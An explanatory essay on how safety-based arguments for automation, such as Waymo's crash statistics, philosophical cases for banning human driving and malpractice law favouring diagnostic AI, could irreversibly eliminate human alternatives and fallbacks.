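# How safety arguments can ratchet toward removing human alternatives to AI

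## What the safety ratchet is

A safety ratchet is a series of steps, each defended on safety grounds, that reduces the human role in a task and is hard to reverse. It can start when a machine does a job, such as driving or medical diagnosis, with fewer accidents or errors than people. As the machine improves, the case for letting people keep doing the job weakens. Courts, insurers, lawmakers and training schools may each respond reasonably, but together leave nobody who can still do the job without the machine.

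### One city, step by step

Phoenix, Arizona, is a good place to follow the sequence. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public there in 2020. In *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, Archer (2026) told local viewers in October that robotaxis are safer than human drivers and that the gap is widest in Phoenix.

The comparison has independent support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate per mile 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, and 68% below across four cities. People leave about half of their crashes unreported, while the companies had to log even a scraped undercarriage. So the researchers took 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person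 would probably have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of the crashes they kept, over about 50 million miles.

How much safer a machine looks than people can depend heavily on the baseline, which is the human performance it is measured against. Waymo's own figures, which count crashes with a reported injury through June 2026, show a 71% reduction in Phoenix and a 90% reduction in San Francisco. IIHS, counting police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, found only a 35% reduction in San Francisco. Phoenix has the widest gap of the large markets in the IIHS count, but San Francisco is well ahead of it in Waymo's. Most of the difference between the two cities in Waymo's figures comes from the human benchmark, which is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while the rates for Waymo's cars are 0.56 and 0.67. Waymo adjusts the benchmark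 for unreported crashes and for the streets its cars use most, and acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and neither set of figures compares the cars with sober, alert drivers alone. Streetsblog USA (2026) covered the IIHS study under a headline that described the human safety bar as "way too low". A stricter baseline could shrink a gap of 70% or more, but it probably wouldn't close it, at least in Phoenix. The evidence also covers only one company. Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage and its competitors do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. A law that favoured "driverless cars" in general would apply the finding to fleets that nobody outside the companies can check.

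Evidence that self-driving cars are safer quickly leads to a moral claim against human driving. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars, then driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, and reported that some medical professionals consider such a record a public health breakthrough. If that is right, a person who insists on driving exposes other people to an avoidable risk. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard go further and argue that human driving should become illegal once self-driving cars are safer.

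The rest of this chain is an illustration, not a record of events in Phoenix. Suppose a commuter driving her own car hits a cyclist. The cyclist's lawyer argues that she had a safer way to make the trip for about the same money, and a jury agrees that choosing to drive was careless. (In medicine, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), expect malpractice law to require machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably better.) Insurers now have to cover verdicts like this one, so they charge more for human driving, and some people give up their cars. This step could fail, because careful machines also make the road safer for the remaining human drivers, which should lower their premiums.

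Suppose a city with a fleet of driverless cars closes its downtown streets to human drivers, at first only on weekend nights, when drunk driving is at its worst. Crashes fall, and the council extends the hours. Parents stop paying for driving lessons that their children may never use, and driving schools close. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls the parents' response "anticipatory disinvestment". Then a faulty software update stops the whole fleet for three days, and the city has too few capable drivers, and too few cars with steering wheels, to get dialysis patients to their clinics. It has lost its fallback, the human practice or older equipment that takes over when the machine fails.

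After the outage, somebody proposes reopening the streets to human drivers. The city's safety officer objects that most of the people who would drive are novices and would crash more often than the drivers of 2026 did. The officer is right, and the safety argument against human drivers is now stronger than it was originally because the earlier steps made the human baseline worse. If the people who keep driving are the keen and well-trained ones, each step could instead make the remaining human drivers look better. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between occupations.

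### What counts as a ratchet, and what doesn't

A safety ratchet depends on whether a human alternative survives, not on whether machines outperform people or replace many human jobs. A human alternative survives if having people do the task is still legal and affordable, and there are people who can still do it. All three conditions have to hold. A legal right to drive is worth little to someone who would have to pay $20,000 a year for insurance, and cheap insurance doesn't help a city where nobody under forty has learned to drive.

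It follows that a case is not a safety ratchet if the step is easy to reverse in practice, not just on paper, or if people keep a usable alternative even though the step is permanent. If a council could reopen its downtown to human drivers next month, with drivers, cars and insurance still available, the closure would be an ordinary traffic rule, however strict. A city might also close its centre to human drivers for good while most residents go on driving everywhere else. The real Phoenix is not a safety ratchet by either test, because only the opening comparison and the beginnings of a moral argument have appeared there so far.

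Keeping a human in the loop is a different thing from keeping a human alternative, and the two are easy to confuse. A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can override, what a machine decides. The standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, shows how that role shrinks. At Level 2, the partial automation on sale in many ordinary cars, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3 the driver may stop supervising in specified conditions but has to remain in the seat and step in on request. Waymo's cars are Level 4: within certain conditions they need no human supervision. (Level 5, which would cover all conditions, does not yet exist.)

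A Level 2 driver is in the loop and is also the fallback, but may not be a good one. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising reduces attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. So a regulator could insist on a human in every vehicle and still, after some years, have nobody who drives well. A city could also run its taxis without humans and keep a few hundred bus drivers in regular practice.

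### Three ways for a human practice to end

A phase-out ends a practice by law, by professional rule or by withdrawing something the practice needs. Who could bring the practice back depends a lot on how it ended.

The clearest case is a ban. A legislature votes to forbid people from driving on public roads, starting on a known date. Opponents know whom to lobby, and a later legislature can quickly repeal the law, though repeal won't restore the driving skills people have lost.

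A job can also disappear without being banned, when an authority stops requiring a trained person to do it. For example, a regulator might drop a rule requiring a safety driver in every robotaxi after finding that the drivers were preventing no crashes. Companies could still employ them, but any that did would be paying a wage their competitors had stopped paying, so the job would disappear. Because this is legally deregulation, anyone looking only for new prohibitions could easily miss it.

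Human driving can also die out through the market. If passengers prefer robotaxis and fewer people buy cars, manufacturers eventually have too few customers for a model with a steering wheel. Nobody decided to end human driving, so there is no decision to reverse and nobody in particular to complain to.

Real cases will often be mixtures. The insurance premium in the Phoenix illustration is a private price, but it has nearly the same effect as a ban for a driver who can't pay it.

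### Safety motives and cost motives

Nearly every step in the chain that saves lives could also save somebody money. A taxi company without drivers pays no drivers' wages, and it gains customers whenever driving yourself becomes more expensive or harder. The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "Bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers gained customers. Susan Dudley tested the theory against her own years in several US administrations and concludes that the pattern is universal, although the moral argument that wins can change dramatically with the administration.

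A safety argument can be right even if some of its supporters profit from it. Waymo profits from its safety figures, but an insurer-funded institute with different interests also found a large reduction in crashes. Concern for safety and financial interest are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Froomkin and colleagues concede that even without pressure from malpractice law, a low enough price could push medicine in much the same direction. If so, reforming liability rules would slow the change less than supporters of reform hope.

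A rough test of whether safety is driving the change is to vary safety and cost separately. Would the human role still shrink if the machine were safer than people but cost more? Would it shrink if the machine were cheaper but no safer? If the second answer is yes, the safety argument may be sincere and true without driving the change. Some of the cases that look most like safety ratchets may turn out to be driven by cost-cutting, even though the machines have a good safety record.

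### Where the word comes from

A mechanical ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn one way and stops it from slipping back. The economist Robert Higgs made the image familiar in the study of government. His *Government Growth* describes how states expanded abruptly in the two world wars and the Great Depression. Much of the wartime expansion ended in peacetime, but some of it stayed, so each war left government larger than before. In the United States, government spending was 7.5% of national output in 1913, 12.1% in 1920 and 27% by 1960. In Higgs's account, law and public attitudes act as the catch. Emergency powers became part of statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings (New York's rent controls date from the Second World War), and people who had opposed big government got used to it.

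Econlib (2014) quotes a good objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, but still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. In Higgs's own table, Swedish government spending rises from 10.4% of national output in 1913 to 64.1% in 1996, the highest figure in the table. Higgs does allow for long-run trends alongside the crises, but a quantity that would have risen anyway can look exactly like a ratchet. The same caution applies to machines that would have replaced people on price alone.

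The political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan (2002) used "The Regulatory Ratchet" as a chapter title in *Going by the Book*, a study of unreasonable regulation first published in 1982. The phrase refers to the tendency of protective rules to tighten more easily than they loosen. Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, describes a mechanism. A rule's burdens are spread thinly over many people, few of whom notice them or could say where they come from. Its benefits go to people who know what they stand to lose, and who have lawyers, suppliers and the regulators themselves on their side. When the rule works badly, complaints tend to lead to another rule. The economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias that if rules always tighten after disasters and never relax in quiet years, the process is heading roughly for a ban on the activity.

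Regulation does not always tighten. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* accepts Hanson's logic but denies that regulation works that way in practice. A follow-up, *The Regulation Ratchet, Revisited*, gives an example from a contributor's medical specialty, where doctors dropped some monitoring rules because the techniques had become safer. Coglianese and Kagan's *Regulation and Regulatory Processes* (2007) notes that governments deregulated major industries in the 1970s and 1980s. But the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* reports that US agencies add thousands of rules a year and seldom remove old ones. Rules do seem to loosen, but usually because someone with a stake in loosening them works to change them.

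A safety ratchet differs from a regulatory one in that repealing the law may not restore what was lost. Firms generally survive a burdensome rule, with staff who still know the business, but if a government lifts a ban on human driving after thirty years, there may be no drivers left. People may have forgotten the skills or never learned them, and nobody may make the equipment any more.

### What has to be weighed

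The safety gains from automation may be real and large. Waymo estimates that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had, 55 of them serious or fatal. Anyone who wants to preserve human driving has to explain what would justify the additional injuries.

Suppose Phoenix kept a modest reserve of a thousand people in practice, each driving 5,000 miles a year that a robotaxi would otherwise have driven. At the Phoenix rates given above, those 5 million miles would lead to about seven extra injury crashes a year, or fewer if the reserve drivers were sober and well trained. Those crashes would have to be weighed against the harm the reserve would prevent in a fleet-wide failure, multiplied by the chance of such a failure. Nobody knows that chance well, but it can at least be estimated.

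Other considerations are harder to measure. People who still practise a task can notice when the machine is getting it wrong. Keeping a choice open has some value while so much about the technology is uncertain (economists call this option value), and some people simply want to keep doing things for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people will lose influence over a society that no longer needs their work. None of these is reported as a rate per million miles, as crashes are, so a hearing that considers crash figures can easily leave them out.

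## The moral case for banning human drivers

The moral argument for outlawing human driving also rests mostly on crash figures, although people made it before there were many figures to support it. In March 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, estimated that the switch to self-driving cars would take about 20 years, and thought the law might then forbid people to drive. He argued that nobody should drive "a two-ton death machine", a phrase that Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (2015) quotes from the Guardian.

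Philosophers and lawyers then worked out the reasons in more detail. Most of them argue that people should stop driving themselves once self-driving cars are safer, affordable and easy to get. As of late 2026, the safety condition is met in a few cities and for most kinds of crash, but some of these arguments require more than that.

### How far the crash data reach

The IIHS figures come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that compares Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. Waymo's own count, which covers more than five times as many miles through June 2026, shows 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its cars had about three of these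 serious crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58.

Almost half of the avoided injury crashes would have happened at intersections, where Waymo expected 404 from human drivers and recorded 15 from its own cars. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93% and those with cyclists by 86%. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell the least, by 48%, and make up nearly half of the injury crashes the cars still have. Other drivers probably caused many of these. In the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle twice. They judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in only 5 of its 64 crashes, and possibly in another 5. The measured gain may therefore understate the gain from replacing the other drivers with machines as well, which helps the case for a ban.

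Both human baselines use police reports from the places where the cars operate, and both leave out freeways. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Teoh and colleagues made no such adjustment, but nearly half of the Waymo crashes in their comparison happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human ones, and they had no mileage figures by speed limit to correct for this. The Waymo was also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so it had no occupant to injure. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on anyone being in its car, fell by the same 82%, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the result.

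Fatal crashes are still too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo and human drivers. The human drivers in the preprint were in 4,895 fatal crashes, a rate that would produce about one in 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would also have none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars were half as deadly, the expected number would be three, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically reliable comparison. The drop in serious injuries makes a large drop in deaths likely, but advocates of a ban usually speak of lives saved, and their evidence so far is mostly about injuries.

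The evidence also comes from one company, in cities with little snow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes shut down after crashes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

### From safer to wrong

Sparrow and Howard published their argument in 2017 under the title *When human beings are like drunk robots*. It goes roughly like this:

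1. Once driverless cars are safer for third parties than human drivers, anyone who takes the wheel adds to the risk that other people face.
2. The added risk is unnecessary, because the machine could have made the same trip.
3. People have a right not to have unnecessary risks imposed on them, so the driver wrongs them.
4. The wrong resembles drunk driving, and the law should forbid it for the same reason.

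Crash data can support only the claim that the machine is safer. The rest of the case for a ban is moral argument, and Sparrow and Howard do little to defend their comparison of human driving to drunk driving. Bhargava and Berkey (2016) make this criticism in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* and then defend the comparison themselves.

They begin with why drunk driving is wrong. A drunk driver wants to get home, as a sober one does, but puts other people at greater risk, and could easily have waited or found a sober driver. From this they derive the principle that if two means serve the same end about equally well, and one puts others at significantly higher risk, a person must use the safer one, even if it involves a modest extra burden. Driving becomes wrong under this principle once self-driving cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve people's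 purposes as reliably, and are safer for others.

Bhargava and Berkey count only Level 5 vehicles as self-driving, so their conclusion does not apply to any car on the road in 2026. Their principle could still apply to single trips. Someone in central Phoenix choosing between a rental car and a robotaxi at the same price faces nearly the choice they describe. Someone who already owns a car usually does not, because driving it is often much cheaper.

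Turner (2025) generalises the idea in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, arguing that it is wrong to continue any harmful practice if an affordable, accessible, less harmful alternative does the same job. Turner's example is surgery without anaesthetic, which plausibly became wrong only when ether and chloroform arrived around the 1840s. The hard condition is that the alternative must do the same job. Drastically lower highway speed limits would save lives, but people would lose a lot of time, so slow driving does not do the same job as fast driving and Turner's principle does not require it.

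A principle this broad could easily rule out too much. Buses are already safer for other people than cars are, and small cars are safer for pedestrians than large ones. Bhargava and Berkey answer that buses run on schedules, get crowded and take longer, and that a large SUV carries more and protects the people inside it. They accept, though, that it is wrong to drive a Hummer among pedestrians when a smaller car would do. These answers are reasonable, but they make the whole argument depend on self-driving cars providing everything that matters about driving.

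People who give up their cars could lose their independence from the operator. A taxi company can close a customer's account or decline to serve a neighbourhood, which can't happen to somebody who owns a car. They could also be left without transport in an emergency. Bhargava and Berkey require the cars to be as reliable as ordinary ones for the purposes people generally have, and a fleet that stopped all at once in an emergency would not meet that requirement. A comparison of ordinary trips on ordinary days would not reveal the problem. The principle could cover this by counting the loss of a fallback as a drawback of giving up driving, but an individual choosing how to get to work has little reason to count it, because her own decision to stop driving barely affects whether the city has enough drivers.

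### Which human drivers?

The size of the added risk depends on who would otherwise be driving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles with average drivers, 0.5 with sober drivers in modern cars, and 0.3 with the machine. A ban then saves 0.7 lives per 100 million miles measured against average drivers, but only 0.2 measured against sober drivers in modern cars. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the estimate of lives saved each year falls from 22,400 to 6,400 when the comparison is with sober drivers in modern cars.

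Teoh and colleagues regard both kinds of baseline as legitimate, since how people drive and how well they could drive are different questions. An immediate total ban would take drunk drivers off the road along with everyone else, and would save the full 0.7. A sober commuter in a new car adds only 0.2, so that is the figure to use when asking whether she does wrong by driving. A legislature also needs to know how much more a ban would save than less drastic measures could. The better those measures work, the closer that difference gets to 0.2.

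Suppose also that sober drivers in modern cars account for 80% of all miles. For the average to be 1.0, the other 20% of miles must have a death rate of 3.0. Handing only those miles to machines would save 0.54 of the possible 0.7, more than three-quarters of the benefit, and let people keep driving the other 80%. But the dangerous miles are hard to identify in advance. People still drive drunk even though it's illegal, so a supporter of a general ban can argue that only removing the steering wheel would make drunk driving impossible. One answer is a car that checks its driver for alcohol and takes over when necessary.

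It isn't clear how much the real gap would shrink. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers caused 28% of US road deaths in 2016, so leaving them out could lower a rate of 1.0 to about 0.72 at best. Newer cars seem to make little difference. Waymo describes a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. That comparison still includes people who drive new cars drunk. Waymo also uses a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so there is no crash rate for them. On the available evidence, the invented example is probably generous to careful human drivers, at least for injuries.

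Assistance systems could narrow the gap further by the time any ban took effect. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes, so on its own it prevents roughly one crash in eight. Future systems may prevent many more crashes while leaving a person at the wheel. If they lowered the rate for sober drivers in the example from 0.5 to 0.35, the gain from a ban would fall to 0.05. A legislature should compare the machine with the human drivers of the year the ban would begin, not those of 2024.

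Bhargava and Berkey would probably not excuse the driver even then. They think any plausible view has to treat a 5% or 10% greater risk to large populations as significant, and 0.35 is about 17% more than 0.3. But if people and machines both became ten times safer, the driver would still impose 17% more risk and, under a percentage threshold, would still be in the wrong, although a tenth as many lives would be at stake. Turner avoids this problem by limiting the principle to practices that cause significant harm. A ban would need a similar limit, stated in deaths or injuries per mile. Otherwise each improvement in the machine could justify a new restriction, however safe human driving had become.

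### Is the added risk big enough to count?

People often impose small, unnecessary risks on each other. A jogger on the pavement might knock somebody over and could use a treadmill instead, but nobody thinks he violates his neighbours' rights. A defender of human driving can therefore argue that the right Sparrow and Howard invoke covers only risks above some threshold, and that ordinary careful driving falls below it. In the invented example, average drivers add one death per 14 million ten-mile trips, and sober drivers in modern cars add one per 50 million.

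The defender can extend this argument with the case of a woman who drives purely for fun. She could have stayed home and watched television, which endangers nobody, so all the risk from her drive is unnecessary. A commuter who drives the same distance instead of taking a robotaxi adds less unnecessary risk than she does, because the robotaxi would have imposed some risk too. So if her drive is permissible, the commute must be as well.

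Bhargava and Berkey accept this logic and conclude that driving on public roads merely for enjoyment is often wrong already. They think current norms don't take the risk to others seriously enough. Many readers will find their conclusion hard to believe, and those who do should also doubt the argument against the commuter.

*Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (Müller and Gogoll, 2020) uses a thought experiment involving a hand grenade to argue that the risk in traffic is not negligible, and that people don't accept risks of this size without compensation. Mobility is the obvious candidate for that compensation. But if a machine can provide the same mobility at less risk, other road users get nothing extra for tolerating the added risk of a human driver. Müller and Gogoll conclude that when autonomous cars become significantly safer, the law should exclude manually driven cars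 from regular traffic.

The argument that each trip carries only a tiny risk is weaker than it looks, because a single drunk trip also usually harms nobody. Legislators forbid drunk driving because millions of such trips together do great harm, and because drivers can easily avoid it. Total harm matters for sober driving too, but the law then has to use the right total, which in the example ranges from 6,400 to 22,400 lives a year depending on the baseline.

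### From wrong to illegal

Turner points out that a practice can be wrong without being a matter for the law. In Justia Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016), the legal scholar Michael Dorf argued for eventually banning human drivers by law. Prudent regulators raise safety standards as equipment improves. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, but nobody today would defend selling a car without them on the ground that drivers can use hand signals. Dorf grants that the case against regulation is strongest when people want to risk only their own lives. Drivers also endanger others, so he finds the case for a ban especially strong.

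Turn signals are an awkward precedent for a ban, because a rule requiring them still lets people drive. The point about risk to others is better, but it limits which harms a ban's supporters can count. They can't count the death of a driver who crashes alone and hurts no one else. Waymo recorded 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with the 72 it expected from human drivers, and in many such crashes the driver is the person most at risk. If half of the deaths in the invented example were drivers killing only themselves, the gain to other people would be 0.35 compared with the average driver and 0.1 compared with the sober one.

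Bhargava and Berkey defend a ban on making and selling new human-driven cars by comparing it with compulsory vaccination. In both cases, the benefit to everyone grows as more people take part. They cite estimates that self-driving cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. That is about 110 lives per percentage point up to 10%, and about 300 per point between 50% and 90%. They add that the ban is easier to defend than a vaccine mandate because it puts nothing into anyone's body and exposes people only to a lower level of a risk they already face.

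The comparison with vaccination has weakened. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers even though almost all the traffic around them is human-driven, so the benefits don't depend on everybody switching. The estimates also stop at 90%, so they don't support removing the last tenth of human driving. A tenth of US traffic would maintain a very large reserve of practiced drivers.

Cost and access affect who could obey a ban. Bhargava and Berkey compare costs for each person and each trip. A self-driving trip that is 25% more expensive may be a modest burden for a rich passenger but a heavy one for a poor passenger. If insurers raise the price of human driving, the comparison changes without any new law. A resident of a snowy rural county may have no driverless service at any price. For people who can't drive at all, a driverless car could be the first car they can use alone, but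 providing that service doesn't require anyone else to stop driving.

For these reasons Bhargava and Berkey reject an immediate ban on driving in most circumstances. They propose a transition, with tax credits for self-driving cars, an extra tax on ordinary ones and perhaps a government programme to buy back old cars. They would ban the sale of new human-driven cars once the cost and safety conditions hold, but let people keep buying and driving used ones for a while.

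This plan is humane, but it could also work as a ratchet. Once nobody can buy a new car with a steering wheel, the cars that people still drive get older every year, and older cars have higher claims rates. The human baseline would get worse, as in the Phoenix illustration, but this time it would do so even if nobody drove any worse. Bhargava and Berkey also want manufacturers to leave out any manual mode that customers would use just for pleasure. A car without that mode may also lack manual controls for an emergency.

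Müller and Gogoll expect car enthusiasts to resist a ban, and they end by proposing a way to reconcile it with the widespread fondness for driving. The ban they defend covers human driving only in regular traffic, and Bhargava and Berkey likewise have no objection to it on private roads and race tracks. That may be fair to people who drive for fun. It would do much less for a city that needs human drivers as a fallback, because a few thousand hobbyists on closed circuits get no practice with pedestrians, delivery vans or ambulances. A human alternative would need people who regularly drive in traffic, and so some exemption from the ban for a reason other than enjoyment.

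### A general duty to automate

The law professor Orly Lobel extends the argument to medicine, finance and public administration. In *Automation Rights* (2024), she proposes a right to demand automation and a duty to deploy it where it outperforms people. She argues that in some circumstances the law should prohibit human intervention altogether.

Lobel finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most firmly on a human in the loop when the stakes are high, which is also when human mistakes do the most harm. She attributes this partly to biases, such as a preference for the status quo, distrust of anything artificial, and people's inflated view of their own performance. She wants policymakers to compare people and machines on six points: results, scale and access, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability.

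She is right that regulators often ask for a machine's error rate without asking for the human one. But to support her conclusion, she needs evidence that human involvement makes the result worse, not just that machines outperform people, because a person and a machine together may do better than either alone. Some of her own examples suggest this. She cites a study by Amit Haim of algorithmic tools that help caseworkers investigate child abuse and neglect. The tools improved the caseworkers' abilities, which is a reason to provide the tools but not to remove the caseworkers. Her aviation example, a rule that airliners flying close together must use autopilot, comes closer to supporting her conclusion.

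For road transport, Lobel relies on the often repeated statistic that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. It comes from a survey by the federal road safety agency, whose investigators recorded the last failure in the chain of events before each crash. They assigned that failure to the driver in 94% of cases, but the agency warned readers not to treat it as the cause of the crash. If a driver brakes too late on a badly lit road, the crash can count toward the 94% even though better lighting might have prevented it. The statistic also doesn't account for new mistakes that a machine would make. Waymo's measured reductions are much better evidence, so advocates of automation no longer need the 94% figure.

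Lobel's six points don't include whether people could take the task back. Her point about prospects for improvement could even make that harder. Machines will often do better on it, and people can't improve at a task the law bars them from, so a later comparison would favour the machine even more. She also asks policymakers to keep job losses separate from evidence about safety. That is sensible when measuring a crash rate, but less so when deciding whether to exclude people, because the workers who lose their jobs may be the only ones who could step in when the machine fails.

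Lobel wrote in December 2024 that there were virtually no legal frameworks mandating automation, even where it had proved safest. Legislators more often tried to restrict it, for example through bills in California to keep human operators in self-driving trucks. The proposals to ban human driving described here come from academics and a car-company executive, and none is a government bill.

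## How liability and insurance make human judgement costly

Courts and insurers can discourage people from doing a task themselves without any legislation. When an injured person sues and a jury decides that a careful defendant would have used a machine, others in the same position learn that working without one is risky. Most such claims fall under negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The injured person has to show that the defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning the care a court expects of a reasonable person or, in medicine, of a competent doctor. A bad outcome alone doesn't prove this. The standard of care can change when better equipment appears.

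### How courts respond to new equipment

The classic American case concerns the T.J. Hooper, a tugboat that sailed the Atlantic coast in 1928 without a working radio, missed the storm warnings and foundered. Coastal tugs had no general custom of carrying radios, and courts sometimes treated that as a full defence. Judge Learned Hand rejected the defence because a suitable radio was cheap and some owners already had one. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

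In a later case Hand gave a rough formula, under which it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. At the Phoenix rates given earlier (1.95 injury crashes per million miles for people and 0.56 for Waymo), taking a robotaxi for a ten-mile trip avoids about 14 injury crashes per million trips. At an invented average cost of $100,000 per crash, the safer ride is worth about $1.40. A commuter who drives herself is then careless only if the robotaxi would have cost her less than $1.40 extra, counting the wait. Somebody who already owns a car is probably safe from such a claim for now, but a claim might succeed against somebody who rents a car when a robotaxi would cost the same.

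Courts have usually been more lenient with doctors. For much of the twentieth century, American doctors were fairly safe from liability if they followed customary practice, and under the "locality rule" they were compared only with doctors in similar communities. Judges thought it unfair to hold a country doctor to the standards of a city teaching hospital. In England, a doctor is still not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, describes this test as a substitute for weighing risks and benefits directly, in a field where lay judgement is inadequate. Since a 1997 decision, the medical opinion must also have a logical basis.

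When courts defer to professional custom, a doctor who tries something better takes on a legal risk that a doctor who lags behind does not. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the supreme court of Washington State found eye specialists negligent for failing to test a patient for glaucoma, even though their profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The court reasoned that the pressure test was cheap and could have protected the patient from serious damage. Critics attacked the decision, and no other court followed it directly, but Froomkin and colleagues call it a harbinger. By 2009 almost half of US states had replaced the test of custom with one of reasonable care.

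Medical standards can change quickly in response to new evidence. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for first responders in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. Reversing a standard seems to be harder. Early studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that hope, but malpractice verdicts continued, and doctors use the monitors in about 85% of US births. If courts treat diagnostic AI the same way, a tool could remain legally required after the evidence for it has weakened.

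### From a better machine to a missing specialist

Froomkin and colleagues begin with a diagnostic system that makes fewer errors of one kind than doctors and no more of the other, such as one that misses fewer tumours without raising more false alarms. Some real tools reduce one kind of error but increase the other, which would make it harder to prove in court that they are better. The system they describe could spread faster than a new scanner because hospitals can send their images to a computer elsewhere, which would also weaken the usual excuse that new equipment is too expensive. A hospital that relied on doctors alone would risk losing lawsuits over diagnoses that the system would have got right, so Froomkin and colleagues expect every hospital and insurer to require its use before long.

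At this stage doctors are still involved, but disagreeing with the machine has become legally risky. If a doctor overrules it and the patient does badly, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the correct diagnosis she rejected. If she accepts a wrong answer, she has usually met the professional standard, unless the answer was absurd. Suppose she is right in 60% of her disagreements with the machine. Overruling it helps her patients on average, but she risks a lawsuit over the other 40% and gets no legal credit for the 60%, so her insurer would prefer that she defer to the machine.

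The hospital's costs rise because it is now paying for both the system and the doctors who check it. To save money, it has fewer doctors check more cases each, and the checks become more superficial. The remaining doctors are still liable for whatever they miss. Froomkin and colleagues see three ways this could end. The doctors might rebel, the cost of insuring them might offset much of the savings, or the machine might become so reliable that hospitals and insurers remove the doctors.

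When a specialty has fewer jobs, fewer students choose it, and medical schools stop hiring people to teach it. Early evidence for this was mixed. In a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools, fear of displacement by AI discouraged many students from considering radiology. But in the United States, the 2017–2018 match, which places graduates in training posts, had the highest percentage of applicants to diagnostic radiology since 2010.

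The last step is the most speculative and concerns data. Diagnostic systems of the kind Froomkin and colleagues describe learn from images that experts have labelled. When a sharper scanner comes out, somebody has to label a new set of images, and the experts may be gone. An old system can sometimes label images for a new one, but only if the same patients go through both procedures. The extra procedure is harmless if it is a photograph of skin, but a CT scan exposes patients to more radiation.

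If the machine also chooses the treatment, its mistakes become even harder to see. A system that always recommends the same drug for a certain cancer produces no new evidence about whether radiation would have worked better. A missed tumour may not be discovered for years, and by then few doctors may be left who would suspect the machine. Froomkin and colleagues call the result a "diagnostic monoculture", in which the medical and legal systems have settled on one mechanised way of diagnosing a condition. They argue that nobody could then be confident that the machine was still good, or still improving, though they don't claim that it must get worse.

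Part of this worry, raised in 2019, is probably out of date, because the language models in more recent trials depend less on expert-labelled scans. Researchers could also keep running trials that compare treatments, although Froomkin and colleagues point out that ethics already limits such trials for deadly diseases. The loss of people who could notice a wrong answer is harder to fix with better software.

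### Does the doctor's override help or harm?

Froomkin and colleagues accept that a doctor and a machine may at first do better together than either does alone, because they make different mistakes. In that case, existing negligence law would protect the doctor's job unless using both cost too much. The problem they describe begins when the machine alone does as well as the pair, which may already have happened for some kinds of diagnosis.

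*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access gained almost nothing from a tool that diagnosed the cases better than they did.

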